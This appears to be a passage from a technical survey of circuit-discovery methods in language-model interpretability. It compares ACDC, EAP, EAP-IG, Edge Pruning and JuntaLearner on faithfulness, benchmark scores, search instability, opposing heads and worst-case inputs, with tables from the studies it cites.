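A kill score of 1 means that ablating the circuit does as much damage as ablating every head. The other heads can respond freely during this test, so a circuit that leaves out its backups gets a low score. A circuit could also get a high score just by including heads that every task needs. A second measure, "net", therefore subtracts the average damage that ablating the circuit does to the model's other tasks.

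Their search method, JuntaLearner, gives each head a weight that controls how often the search selects it. At each step, it ablates several sets of heads and raises the weights of the heads in the sets whose ablation does the most damage. The sets shrink as the search proceeds, and in GPT-2 small they go from 20 heads to 10, 6, 3 and 1. A large set may include both a name mover and its backups, so ablating it can reveal their joint effect. The smaller sets then help separate the contributions of individual heads. Finally, the method ranks all the heads, and a circuit of any given size consists of the highest-ranked ones.

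Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested this on five tasks in each of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives averages over the fifteen combinations of task and model and over a range of circuit sizes, with extra weight on small circuits. Matryoshka Attribution, another method from 2026, learns what to keep when everything else is ablated.

| How heads were ranked | Kill | Faithfulness | Net |
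|---|---|---|---|
| JuntaLearner, best settings for each task and measure | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.54 |
| JuntaLearner, one setting per model | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| Ablating one head at a time | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Matryoshka Attribution | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.36 |
| EAP-IG | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.29 |

The top row makes the results look better than they should, because the researchers chose its settings using the same scores shown there. With one setting per model, JuntaLearner is only about 0.01 ahead of ablating heads one at a time. Holding other heads at their normal outputs, which corrected the IOI ranking, lowered all three scores in GPT-2 small and Llama and improved only the net score in Qwen. Ablating heads one at a time gives a badly wrong picture of the name movers, but across these tasks it was nearly as good a guide as ablating whole sets. JuntaLearner has a clearer advantage in speed on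 the largest model, where the slowest task took it about 15 minutes, compared with 97 for single ablations.

Matryoshka Attribution nearly matches JuntaLearner on faithfulness but scores 0.10 lower on kill. This fits how the methods learn, since Matryoshka Attribution ablates everything outside the circuit and JuntaLearner ablates the circuit itself. A researcher who measured only faithfulness would have thought the two sets of circuits about equally good.

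### Parts that push against the answer

Negative heads in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the name that the name movers promote, and Gao and Gao's "brakes" do something similar for labels. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers in their model also tended to lower the logit of the top-ranked token. When the researchers ablated an attention layer that had strongly raised this token's logit, the MLP layers lowered it less.

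A part that opposes the answer can look like a backup. Suppose some heads together add 4 to the right answer's score, and a later layer subtracts a quarter of whatever they add, for a total of 3. If we ablate a head that supplies 2 of the 4, the later layer subtracts 0.5 instead of 1, and the total is 1.5. The score has fallen by 1.5 rather than 2, although no other part has started adding to it. Rushing and Nanda cite work by Callum McDougall and colleagues that explains part of the IOI backup behaviour this way.

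Opposing parts also make the shortfall ambiguous. Suppose that every part adds or subtracts a fixed amount, ablated parts contribute nothing, and the circuit's parts add 3 in total. The omitted parts include helpful ones that add H in total and opposing ones that subtract O. The full model scores 3 + H − O, so the shortfall is H − O, and different values of H and O can produce the same shortfall.

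| Omitted help (H) | Omitted opposition (O) | Full model | Circuit | Shortfall | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1.50 |

The first two circuits have the same shortfall, though one omits nine times as much as the other. The third seems perfect, but the helpful parts it leaves out contribute more than the ones it contains. If we found those missing parts and added them without the opposing ones, the circuit's score would rise to 7 and its faithfulness to 2.33, so it would look much worse despite being more complete.

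The amounts of help and opposition also vary between prompts in a real model. They may cancel on average even when the circuit scores far too high on some prompts and far too low on others, and an average score would not reveal these errors.

### Circuits that score higher than the model

O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, report circuits that "outperform or match the full model". They trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of GPT-2 small's attention heads for ten prompts, some with a right answer and some without. They included a head in the circuit if it often produced features that appear only when there is a right answer. To test the circuits, they replaced the outputs of all other heads with values from corrupted prompts and left the MLP layers running.

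| | Heads | IOI logit difference | Greater-than probability difference | Cutoff sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 144 | 3.55 | 76.96% | 5.57% |
| O'Neill and Bui's circuits | 40 | 3.62 | 76.54% | 5.76% |
| Published circuits | 26 (IOI) | 4.11 | 71.30% | 5.50% |
| All heads ablated | 0 | −3.55 | −40.32% | −0.06% |

On IOI, both circuits score higher than the model. O'Neill and Bui write that their greater-than circuit significantly surpasses GPT-2, but their table shows this only for cutoff sharpness. The circuit's probability difference is slightly lower than GPT-2's.

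Their IOI circuit is a better account of GPT-2 small than the published one, although they describe it as slightly worse because its logit difference is smaller. Its normalised faithfulness is 1.01 (7.17 / 7.10), while the published circuit's is 1.08 (7.66 / 7.10). The published circuit makes the right name about 61 times as probable as the wrong one, compared with 35 times in the full model, so it lacks whatever keeps the model's ratio lower.

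Missing negative heads can't be the whole explanation, because the published circuit already includes the ones Wang and colleagues identified. Other omitted heads may also oppose the answer, and this test would exaggerate their effect. With all heads ablated, the model favoured the wrong name as strongly as it normally favours the right one. If an omitted head normally subtracts 0.2 from the logit difference by lowering the logit of whichever name the model favours, its replacement value lowers the wrong name's logit instead and adds 0.2. Leaving the head out therefore raises the circuit's logit difference by 0.4.

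van Breda and Acar (2026), in *Explaining the Explainer*, tested circuits on cases that the full model gets wrong. Their model does symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits a set of data points. It writes the formula one token at a time, from a vocabulary of about twenty. The circuits are for single operations, such as sine or logarithm, and contain 40–78% of the components that the researchers searched.

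For each circuit, van Breda and Acar took 100 examples where the full model did not have the right operation among its three most likely tokens. When they ran the circuit alone on these examples, it put the right operation in its top three up to 23.2% of the time. The gains were larger for logarithms, exponentials and sines, which the full model handles less well, and there was no gain for powers. Van Breda and Acar suggest that the circuits are specialised modules that do better without interference from unrelated computation.

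Opposing parts could produce such gains, but so could other things. The full model scores zero on these examples because the researchers selected its failures, so the circuit could not do worse. Three different tokens picked at random from twenty would include the right one 15% of the time. A sine circuit that favoured sine on every input would also appear to improve on the model. To know whether a circuit is better overall, we would need to subtract from its gains the examples that the full model gets right and the circuit gets wrong.

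Their results for logarithms, on formulas that the model can reconstruct, show more directly that a circuit can score higher than the full model. The full model ranks the logarithm first on 31% of these examples, and two of the circuits behave differently. One, with 50 components, ranks it first on 66%. The other, with 47 components and selected by its logit score instead of its accuracy, never ranks it first but has it in the top two on 96%. Van Breda and Acar's definition of faithfulness allows a difference of ten percentage points in either direction, but their search penalises only scores that are too low, and they count the 66% circuit as correct.

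A circuit that outperforms the model on one task may be useful for that task, but it doesn't explain why the model is less confident or makes more mistakes.

*MIB*'s circuit performance ratio rewards circuits that outperform the full model (faithfulness above 1), while its circuit-model distance penalises them, so which method ranks higher can depend on the measure. Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner and Matryoshka Attribution on twelve of the benchmark's combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher performance ratio, mostly because its circuits scored above 1. But its faithfulness differed from 1 by an average of about 0.92, compared with 0.24 for JuntaLearner, so it did worse on the distance measure.

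## Search methods that miss better circuits

A circuit may also do worse than the full model because the search missed a better one of the same size. GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges, and the number of ways to choose 1,000 of them has more than 1,900 digits, so no method can try them all.

A search sometimes returns a circuit when a better one exists. *MechRL* trained its pruning program on twelve tasks and then ran it on new ones, starting each time from the 3,000 edges that EAP-IG ranked highest. On one new task, a simple logic problem ("Statement A is true. Statement B matches statement A. Statement B is"), the program first returned a circuit with 1,175 edges and a faithfulness of 0.826 on the scale based on KL divergence. After a little more training on that task, it found one with 290 edges and a faithfulness of 0.920.

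### Deleting one edge at a time

ACDC starts with the full model and works backwards from the logits. At each node it goes through the incoming edges in turn, replaces the value on one edge with the value from a corrupted prompt, and runs the model again. It deletes the edge for good if

KL(circuit without the edge) − KL(circuit with the edge) < τ

where both divergences are from the full model and τ is a threshold that the researcher chooses. A higher threshold gives a smaller circuit.

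Losses below the threshold can still add up over many deletions, and ACDC never restores an edge it has deleted. On IOI, a total loss of about 0.69 is as bad as picking one of the two names at random.

The order of deletion matters too. Suppose edge A can do the same work as edges B and C together, so the model needs either A or the pair. If ACDC reaches A first, it deletes A at no cost and then has to keep both B and C. If it reaches B and C first, it deletes both and keeps A. The two circuits behave identically, but one is twice as large. (ACDC loses backup parts for the same reason.)

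Within a layer, ACDC goes through the heads by number, although the numbering is arbitrary. Conmy and colleagues normally went from the highest number to the lowest, but found that the opposite order gave better circuits on the induction task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen, Jin and colleagues varied the order on the IOI task and kept the threshold fixed. The resulting circuits had 353 edges on average. Only 174 edges appeared in every circuit, while 608 appeared in at least one.

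The search is even less stable when its goal is to match the full model's logit difference instead of minimising KL divergence. In one such run on IOI by Conmy and colleagues, the circuit's logit difference ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 as it shrank, compared with 4.11 for the full model. When the circuit's logit difference is above the model's, deleting a helpful edge brings the two closer, so the search removes edges that it would have kept if the circuit's were below.

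### Estimating all edges from gradients

ACDC has to run the model once for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching, or EAP, estimates the effect of every edge from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of an edge is

(z′ − z) · ∇L

Here z is the vector the edge carries on the clean prompt, and z′ is the vector it carries on the corrupted prompt. L is a loss, usually the negative of the task score, and ∇L is its gradient on the clean prompt with respect to the input of the node where the edge ends. The researcher then builds a circuit from the edges whose scores have the largest absolute values.

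This formula assumes the loss changes linearly between z and z′. Suppose an edge carries a single number, and the task score equals that number up to a maximum of 2. The number is 6 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Corrupting the edge lowers the task score from 2 to 0, but the gradient at 6 is zero, so EAP gives this essential edge a score of zero.

EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues introduced in 2024, averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts:

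(z′ − z) · (1/m) × (sum of ∇L at the inputs x′ + (k/m)(x − x′), for k = 1 to m)

The inputs x and x′ are the token vectors of the clean and corrupted prompts, and Hanna and colleagues use five steps (m = 5). If the number in the example changes linearly with the input, the five points are 1.2, 2.4, 3.6, 4.8 and 6. The gradient is 1 at the first point and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.2 and the estimated change is −6 × 0.2 = −1.2. With more steps, the estimate would approach the true change of −2.

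EAP also fails completely when the loss is KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the divergence from the full model is at its minimum of zero, so the gradient is zero for every edge. EAP-IG avoids this because it also takes gradients at blended inputs.

Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG in GPT-2 small, mostly with circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges. On greater-than, EAP-IG's normalised faithfulness was about 0.1 higher at small sizes. On a task that asks for a capital city's country, it was at least 0.2 higher at every size. The difference was largest on subject–verb agreement, where EAP's circuits were useless until they had 1,000 edges. Many of the edges EAP chose came from heads with no incoming edges, and once the researchers removed these edges, nothing remained of the circuits with 100 and 200 edges. Unlike EAP, the other methods gave a high score to the edge this task needs from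 the token vectors to the first MLP layer.

On IOI, though, both gradient methods levelled off at a faithfulness of about 0.6. When Hanna and colleagues instead corrupted each edge and measured the effect, the circuits quickly passed 0.8. Approximation errors therefore accounted for at least half of the shortfall in the gradient methods' circuits. This gap appeared only when the researchers scored edges by logit difference, not by KL divergence.

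### Learning which edges to keep together

Even exact measurements of single edges can mislead. In the example with A, B and C, corrupting any one edge has no effect, so all three score zero although the model needs some of them. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024) instead search over all edges together in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*.

Edge Pruning gives every edge a mask w between 0 and 1, and each node receives

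sum over incoming edges of [w × z + (1 − w) × z′]

A mask of 1 keeps an edge, and a mask of 0 replaces its value with the corrupted one. The model's weights stay fixed. Gradient descent adjusts the masks to reduce the KL divergence from the full model, while a penalty pushes more and more of them towards zero. A second set of masks can switch off all edges out of a node at once, which speeds up the search. The method finally rounds every mask to 0 or 1.

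The gradient for each mask depends on the current values of all the others. For example, once the mask values for B and C have fallen, the gradient pushes strongly toward keeping A.

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on IOI prompts with 30 sentence patterns, and measured the KL divergence on separate test prompts. Each circuit in the table leaves out 96.6% of the edges and keeps about 1,100.

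| Search method | KL divergence, 200 prompts used in search | 400 prompts | 100,000 prompts | Search time, 200 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.47 | 3.66 | 3.78 | 21 seconds |
| ACDC | 0.92 | 0.88 | too slow to run | 5.2 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 46 minutes |

At the same size, Edge Pruning's circuit has 73% less divergence than ACDC's. Edge Pruning also needed only about 390 edges to match an ACDC circuit with about 1,040. More prompts did not help EAP, so its problem is not a small sample. Part of EAP's poor result may come from Bhaskar and colleagues choosing the edges with the highest scores. Hanna and colleagues got more faithful circuits by building outwards from the logits. Bhaskar and colleagues also did not test EAP-IG.

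On the greater-than task, Edge Pruning again clearly beat both methods, especially for small circuits. Its advantage was much smaller on IOI prompts with a single sentence pattern. Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that scoring edges separately works well enough when the task is this simple.

They also applied the method to CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model, on the task of judging whether expressions such as "(not False) and False" are true. A circuit with 1,041 of the model's 3.9 million edges answered 79.25% correctly, compared with 82% for the full model. With three worked examples in the prompt, a circuit with 1,464 edges answered 87.25% correctly, compared with 89.25% for the full model. Each circuit contains less than 0.04% of the edges, so a very small circuit can perform nearly as well as the full model, at least in accuracy.

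A powerful search can also find circuits where none exist. Conmy and colleagues shuffled the weights of a small transformer and found that an older method, which learns masks over nodes, could still find circuits that partly reproduced the original model's behaviour.

### The benchmark and its two scores

Comparisons like these use different prompts, circuit sizes and ablations. *MIB*, the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, uses the same ones for every method. It covers IOI, arithmetic and two kinds of multiple-choice question, but not the greater-than task, and includes four models from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues found that gradient-based scores and learned masks did best.

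A method produces circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the edges, and gets two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve of faithfulness against size. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between that curve and a faithfulness of 1.

CMD gives small circuits very little weight because it measures size as a share of all edges. A method whose circuits recovered nothing below 2% of the edges and matched the model perfectly from there on would have a CMD of 0.02. Random circuits in GPT-2 small have a CMD of 0.75 on IOI, as we would expect if they recovered nothing up to half the edges and the curve then rose in a straight line to 1. For the control model in Elimadi's study, whose 512-edge IOI circuit fell 27 percentage points short, we calculate a CMD of about 0.05. More than half of that comes from circuits with over 12% of the edges, which few researchers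 would want to study.

The 2025 shared task invited researchers to improve on these methods. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept EAP-IG's way of scoring and changed how the scores lead to a circuit. They tested three ideas:

- **Resampling.** They recalculated the scores on ten random resamples of the prompts and dropped edges whose effect was not consistently positive or negative. In GPT-2 small on IOI, 9.1% of edges with a noticeable score changed sign between samples.
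- **A minimum share of helpful edges.** They filled part of the circuit with the edges that help most, and only then chose by size of effect alone. Otherwise the circuit can contain too many edges that lower the score.
- **Exact optimisation.** The usual procedure adds edges step by step from the logits backwards. They used integer linear programming to find the connected circuit with the highest total score.

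Combining the second and third ideas lowered the circuit-model distance (CMD) on the public test set in four of six task-model pairs, but never by more than 5%, and raised it in the other two. For IOI in GPT-2 small, CMD fell from 0.0308 to 0.0294.

Exact optimisation found circuits with much higher total scores, but they were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the edge scores themselves do not reflect the edges' true importance well enough. Adding up separate scores also cannot account for edges that replace or depend on each other.

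*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* reports results on hidden test prompts. The table shows CMD, where lower is better. Nikankin and colleagues' entry in the table uses all three ideas.

| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Multiple choice, Llama-3.1 8B | Harder science questions, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
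| EAP-IG | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Nikankin and colleagues | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | not entered |

IOI has little room for improvement by this measure. On the multiple-choice tasks in Llama, however, the newer methods do worse than plain EAP, which itself leaves an average gap of 9 to 18 percentage points.

CPR, the average faithfulness over all circuit sizes, rose from 1.20 with EAP to 1.85 with EAP-IG for IOI in GPT-2 small. The best entry, by Mondorf and colleagues, reached 2.43 by averaging the scores of three EAP variants and of an Edge Pruning run that started from EAP-IG's scores. These circuits contain mostly helpful edges and favor the right name over the wrong one far more strongly than the full model does. Searching only for task performance can thus remove the shortfall, but the resulting circuits no longer match the model.

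*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) makes the related objection that CMD penalizes a method for correctly finding strong negative parts, because the method will put them into its small circuits and those circuits will have low faithfulness.

The benchmark also includes a model that Mueller and colleagues trained to contain a known circuit. In that model, the version of EAP that uses average values ranks a real circuit edge above an edge outside the circuit 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the version that uses corrupted prompts. But on IOI in GPT-2 small, the average-value version finds less faithful circuits, with a CMD of 0.29 compared with 0.03. So the method that finds more faithful circuits is not always better at identifying the right edges.

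### Circuits that change with the sample and the wording

If a search returns a different circuit each time, it may keep missing the best one. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) studied why EAP-IG finds different circuits. They drew four samples of 1,000 prompts from the same set of about 10,000 and used each sample to search for a circuit. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number that appear in either.

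Wu and colleagues trace part of the instability to how EAP-IG averages gradients. It gives every step on the path between the prompts the same weight, even if the edge's value barely changes during that step. Suppose the value rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first half of the path and to 1 in the second, and the gradient is 1 in the first half and 0 in the second. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gets 0.5. Their method, CEAP, multiplies each gradient by the change during its own step and gets 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, which is the edge's actual contribution along the path.

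When the output is a sum of separate branches, CEAP provably gives a higher score to the branch whose corruption matters more, while EAP-IG may not. In the CEAP paper's tests on three tasks, including IOI and greater-than, CEAP's circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's, and often more, but were only about as faithful. This suggests that unstable scores don't cause much of the shortfall, since steadier circuits should otherwise have done better.

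When a circuit changes with the wording of the prompt, the cause is different. In GPT-2 small, the circuits for subject–verb agreement fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues found similar differences between patterns on IOI and greater-than, and concluded that the model itself uses different parts for different wordings, which better scoring would not change.

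Faithfulness on single prompts also varies widely. For one prompt, a circuit with 31 edges had a normalised faithfulness within 0.27 of the ideal value of 1, but a larger circuit was off by about 80. Wu and colleagues found that extreme values usually occur when the full model's score hardly differs between the clean and corrupted prompts. Normalising divides by this difference, so if it is 0.001, an error of 0.08 in the circuit's score becomes an error of 80.

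The researcher's settings can also change the circuit. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) used EAP-IG to find circuits for the greater-than task in a Llama model. Changing how EAP-IG combines scores across prompts and which replacement values it uses produced a circuit whose overlap with the typical circuit was only 0.086.

Two circuits that share few edges can still both perform well. Chen and colleagues added a penalty to a mask-learning method to discourage it from reusing edges. They found two IOI circuits in GPT-2 small, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, that both gave the right name every time under zero ablation. The circuits share 96 edges, about twice as many as expected by chance. This test counts only right answers, so the circuits may still differ from the model in how strongly they favor the right name.

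Bhaskar and colleagues ran Edge Pruning from twelve random starting points. Pairs of the resulting IOI circuits overlapped by roughly 0.5 to 0.65, but the KL divergence stayed between about 0.265 and 0.305. If the search often got stuck on poor circuits by bad luck, some runs should have been much better than others. The search may have come close to the best it can do with that number of edges, although all twelve runs could share the same weakness.

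### What better search leaves over

In two comparisons on IOI at around 1,000 edges, better search removed between half and three quarters of the shortfall, though the two studies measured it differently. Hanna and colleagues replaced gradient estimates with real interventions and raised faithfulness from 0.6 to over 0.8, removing about half of the shortfall. Edge Pruning reduced KL divergence from ACDC's 0.92 to 0.25, removing about three quarters. Compared with EAP, Edge Pruning removed 93%.

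The estimate for the greater-than task is rougher. EAP-IG gained about 0.1 over EAP at small sizes. In Elimadi's control model, EAP-IG circuits with 128 to 1,000 edges still fell 0.07 to 0.12 short. If both results held for the same circuits, EAP-IG would have removed about half of EAP's shortfall.

The remaining gap between the best circuits found so far and the full model is an upper limit on the loss due to size, because nobody has shown that those circuits are the best possible. Li and Janson's search, for example, found IOI and greater-than circuits that were smaller than the published ones and had much lower divergence.

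The docstring task shows that search is not always the problem. Conmy and colleagues tested the published circuit by ablating edges, which its discoverers had not been able to do, and compared it with circuits from ACDC:

| Circuit | Edges | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 1,377 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Published circuit | 37 | −1.6 | 1.1 |
| ACDC, high threshold | 34 | −1.7 | 1.2 |
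| ACDC, using logit difference | 98 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| ACDC, low threshold | 258 | 0.58 | 0.33 |

At about the same size, the circuit ACDC found performed no better than the one researchers had found by hand. ACDC's 98-edge circuit recovered most of the logit difference. The published docstring circuit therefore seems too small, unless a method that considers all edges together can find a much better circuit with 37 edges.

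## One circuit for many kinds of input

A circuit search usually scores each edge by its average effect over hundreds of prompts, and a faithfulness score is usually an average too. If the full model handles some prompts differently from others, a circuit can match the model on average and still fail to match it on particular prompts. For example, GPT-2 small picks the wrong name on about 9 in 1,000 IOI prompts, but the published IOI circuit picks the right name on most of those prompts.

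Some tasks have more varied prompts than others. Greater-than prompts all follow the same sentence pattern, while the test set for induction is ordinary web text.

### Induction in ordinary text

The task score for induction is the log-probability of the right next token, which depends on the logits of every token in the vocabulary. To match the full model, a circuit has to repeat earlier text and give low probability to words that don't fit the grammar or topic. A logit difference between two names doesn't measure most of this, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out.

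For example, an IOI circuit without the parts that make the model predict a name might give "Mary" and "John" each half the probability that the full model does. The logit difference between the names would stay the same, but the log-probability of "Mary" would fall by 0.69.

An induction circuit performs worse because it leaves out parts of the model that have nothing to do with repetition. This may be one reason it beat the full model on only 3% of inputs in Shi and colleagues' test.

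Repetition is also more complicated in ordinary text than in the usual examples. Redwood Research studied it in *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* (2022), using a network with two layers of eight heads and no MLP layers. Two heads in the second layer are induction heads, which do the copying.

Causal scrubbing tests an explanation by resample ablation. Researchers state which inputs to a component matter, then replace all the others with values from a different text. If the explanation is right, the model should perform as well as before.

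This study replaced only inputs to the two induction heads. The rest of the network ran on the real text, so it still had information about grammar and topic. When the two heads received all their inputs from another text, the average loss (the negative log-probability of the actual next token) rose from 0.160 to 0.213. An explanation's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovers.

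In the standard explanation, a previous-token head in the first layer records the preceding token at each position. When the text reaches "Durs" again, an induction head finds the position where the recorded token matches the current one and copies "ley" from that position. If this explanation were complete, the induction head's queries and values would need only the token vectors, and its keys would need only the previous-token head's output.

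| What the induction heads may use | Only queries restricted | Only keys restricted | Only values restricted | All restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also four first-layer heads with no restrictions | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
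| Three of those heads limited to the current token, for queries only | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Also some exceptions for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The standard explanation recovers only about a third of what the induction heads contribute. For example, it leaves out that the heads seem to match more than one token, so they respond more strongly when both "D" and "urs" have occurred before. The previous-token head also doesn't always attend to the previous token. It behaves differently after "a" or "an", at full stops, and around curly quotation marks, which the tokenizer splits in two.

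The fourth explanation recovers the most, but it gives little detail about how the four unrestricted heads work. The Redwood researchers gave up a few percentage points in the last two rows to get a more specific account.

They scored only predictions that follow tokens after which repeating earlier text is generally a better guide than word-pair frequencies. They did not check whether repetition gave the right answer in each case. When they scored all tokens, the explanations recovered less. Many of the missing details matter only in some passages, so a search that averages over a lot of text could easily drop them.

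### Different wordings of one task

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* tests whether a circuit found on one version of a task works on another. The IOI versions change the order of the names, use the passive voice, add a third person or an extra sentence, or replace the names with "Person X" and "Person Y". For each version, the researchers used EAP-IG on 600 prompts to find a circuit with 5% of the model's edges, then tested it on 200 prompts from each comparable version.

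They compared each transferred circuit with the one found on the target version. They counted a transfer as failed if the difference in faithfulness was larger than expected from the choice of test prompts. Across four tasks and three models, circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of 136 pairs of versions, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7.

For IOI in GPT-2 small, none of the seven pairs transferred both ways. The circuit for names had a faithfulness of 0.56 on the lettered prompts, compared with 0.83 for the circuit dedicated to those prompts. The circuit for lettered prompts had a faithfulness of 0.60 on the prompts with names, compared with 0.73 for the dedicated circuit.

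Some losses were much larger. In one task, the prompt lists eight objects, each in its own box, and the model has to name the object in one of the boxes. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit found on questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.27 on questions about the last object, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions.

The model may use partly different components for different versions of a prompt, but the search method also matters, as the results for name order in GPT-2 small show. The opening clause of an IOI prompt can put either the correct name or the repeated name first. The researchers searched for circuits both with EAP-IG and by ablating each edge and measuring the effect directly.

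| Prompts used in the search | EAP-IG, right name first | EAP-IG, repeated name first | Direct, right name first | Direct, repeated name first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right name first | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Repeated name first | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Both orders | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.95 |

A single circuit can work well on both orders, but the searches on mixed prompts did not find one. With EAP-IG, the circuit found on mixed prompts did worse on each order than the circuit found on that order alone. The direct method, using prompts of only one order, found a circuit of the same size with a faithfulness of 0.93 on one order and 0.94 on the other.

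A single circuit can even cover two unrelated tasks. The researchers mixed equal numbers of IOI prompts and prompts that repeat a list of names, then used EAP-IG to search for one circuit in GPT-2 small. This mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.63 on both tasks. The circuit found on IOI alone had 0.63 on IOI but 0.24 on the lists, and the circuit found on lists alone had 0.60 on lists but −0.47 on IOI. Nearly all the mixed circuit's edges (98%) also appeared in at least one of the other two circuits.

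So a circuit can score well on a varied set of prompts even if the model doesn't handle them all in the same way. The mixing result appeared less consistently with EAP, the cruder gradient method, and was absent in two of nine pairs of tasks.

*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each IOI prompt and then groups similar circuits. In GPT-2, the groups depend strongly on the order of the names. In Pythia, they depend more on the surface wording. Researchers choosing prompts therefore can't assume that a difference that matters in one model will matter in another.

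### Single prompts and single positions

A circuit found on a single prompt can still do poorly on that prompt, which suggests that averaging over prompts is not the main problem. *Query Circuits* (Wu and Barez, 2026) tested such circuits using EAP-IG on IOI in GPT-2 small. Circuits with 1,000 edges, each found on a single prompt, recovered on average less than 50% of the model's performance on that prompt. The circuit found on the whole dataset recovered about 65% of the model's overall performance.

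The 65% may be somewhat inflated, because scores that are too high on some prompts can offset low ones on others. Still, the single-prompt circuits clearly weren't better. Wu and Barez think the gradients are noisy, so some irrelevant edges get high scores on any one prompt. Averaging over many prompts reduces these accidental scores.

They got better results by running the search on the original prompt and on paraphrases of it. This gives several circuits, and they keep the one that best matches the model on the original prompt. They tested the method on multiple-choice exam questions in Llama-3.2-1B, which has 386,713 edges. To measure the match, they used

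1 − |full model − circuit| / |full model − fully ablated model|

with negative values counted as zero. Circuits with 5,000 edges, or 1.3% of the total, scored 0.6 on average. A search that used only the original question needed about 200,000 edges to reach that level.

Some of this improvement may be luck, because the method picks the best of several circuits using the same prompt it is finally scored on. But the circuits do overlap. For one IOI prompt, Wu and Barez compared the circuits found on the prompt and its paraphrases with the circuit for the whole task. Each had 500 edges, and 66 appeared in all of them, whereas circuits chosen at random would share almost none.

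Averaging over the positions within a prompt causes similar problems. Most search methods add up an edge's scores over all token positions, then keep the edge at every position or at none. If an edge scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the total is zero and the search drops it.

In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) stopped scores from cancelling between positions for IOI in GPT-2 small. This changed about 17% of the edges in the top 1%, whereas using a different sample of prompts changed only about 4%.

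They then searched for circuits that can include an edge at some positions and leave it out at others. On greater-than, these circuits were about as faithful as ordinary circuits with orders of magnitude more edges. Part of the difference comes from counting each edge in an ordinary circuit once per position. A greater-than prompt has about twelve tokens, so an edge that matters at only one of them would count about twelve times in an ordinary circuit.

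In IOI, positions don't line up between prompts with different sentence patterns. Haklay and colleagues used a language model to divide the prompts into matching parts, then selected edges for each part. The resulting circuits were again smaller than ordinary ones at the same faithfulness. Some edges in an ordinary circuit are evidently there only because the search couldn't restrict them to the positions where they help.

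### The worst inputs

An average is also a poor guide to the worst cases. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differ most from the full model. For each task, they paired each of 1,000 clean prompts with each of 1,000 corrupted ones, ran the circuit on all one million pairs with resample ablation, and measured the KL divergence between the circuit's output and the full model's.

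| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Docstring | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

Even the average divergences are very high, since guessing at random between the two names in IOI would give only about 0.69. This is probably partly because they paired every clean prompt with every corrupted one, so the two prompts could differ in the object and the place as well as in the names. Li and Janson also found much higher divergences with random prompts than with matched ones.

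For docstring, the replacement values seem to be the main problem in the worst cases. Seven of the ten worst pairs had the same corrupted prompt, which contained the argument `file`. On these pairs, the circuit tended to answer `file`, although the clean prompt had no such argument. These failures reflect that corrupted prompt more than the clean prompts.

The worst greater-than pairs combine a late start year such as 94, which leaves few valid answers, with a corrupted year of 01, which makes nearly every answer valid. Even in the ten worst cases, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

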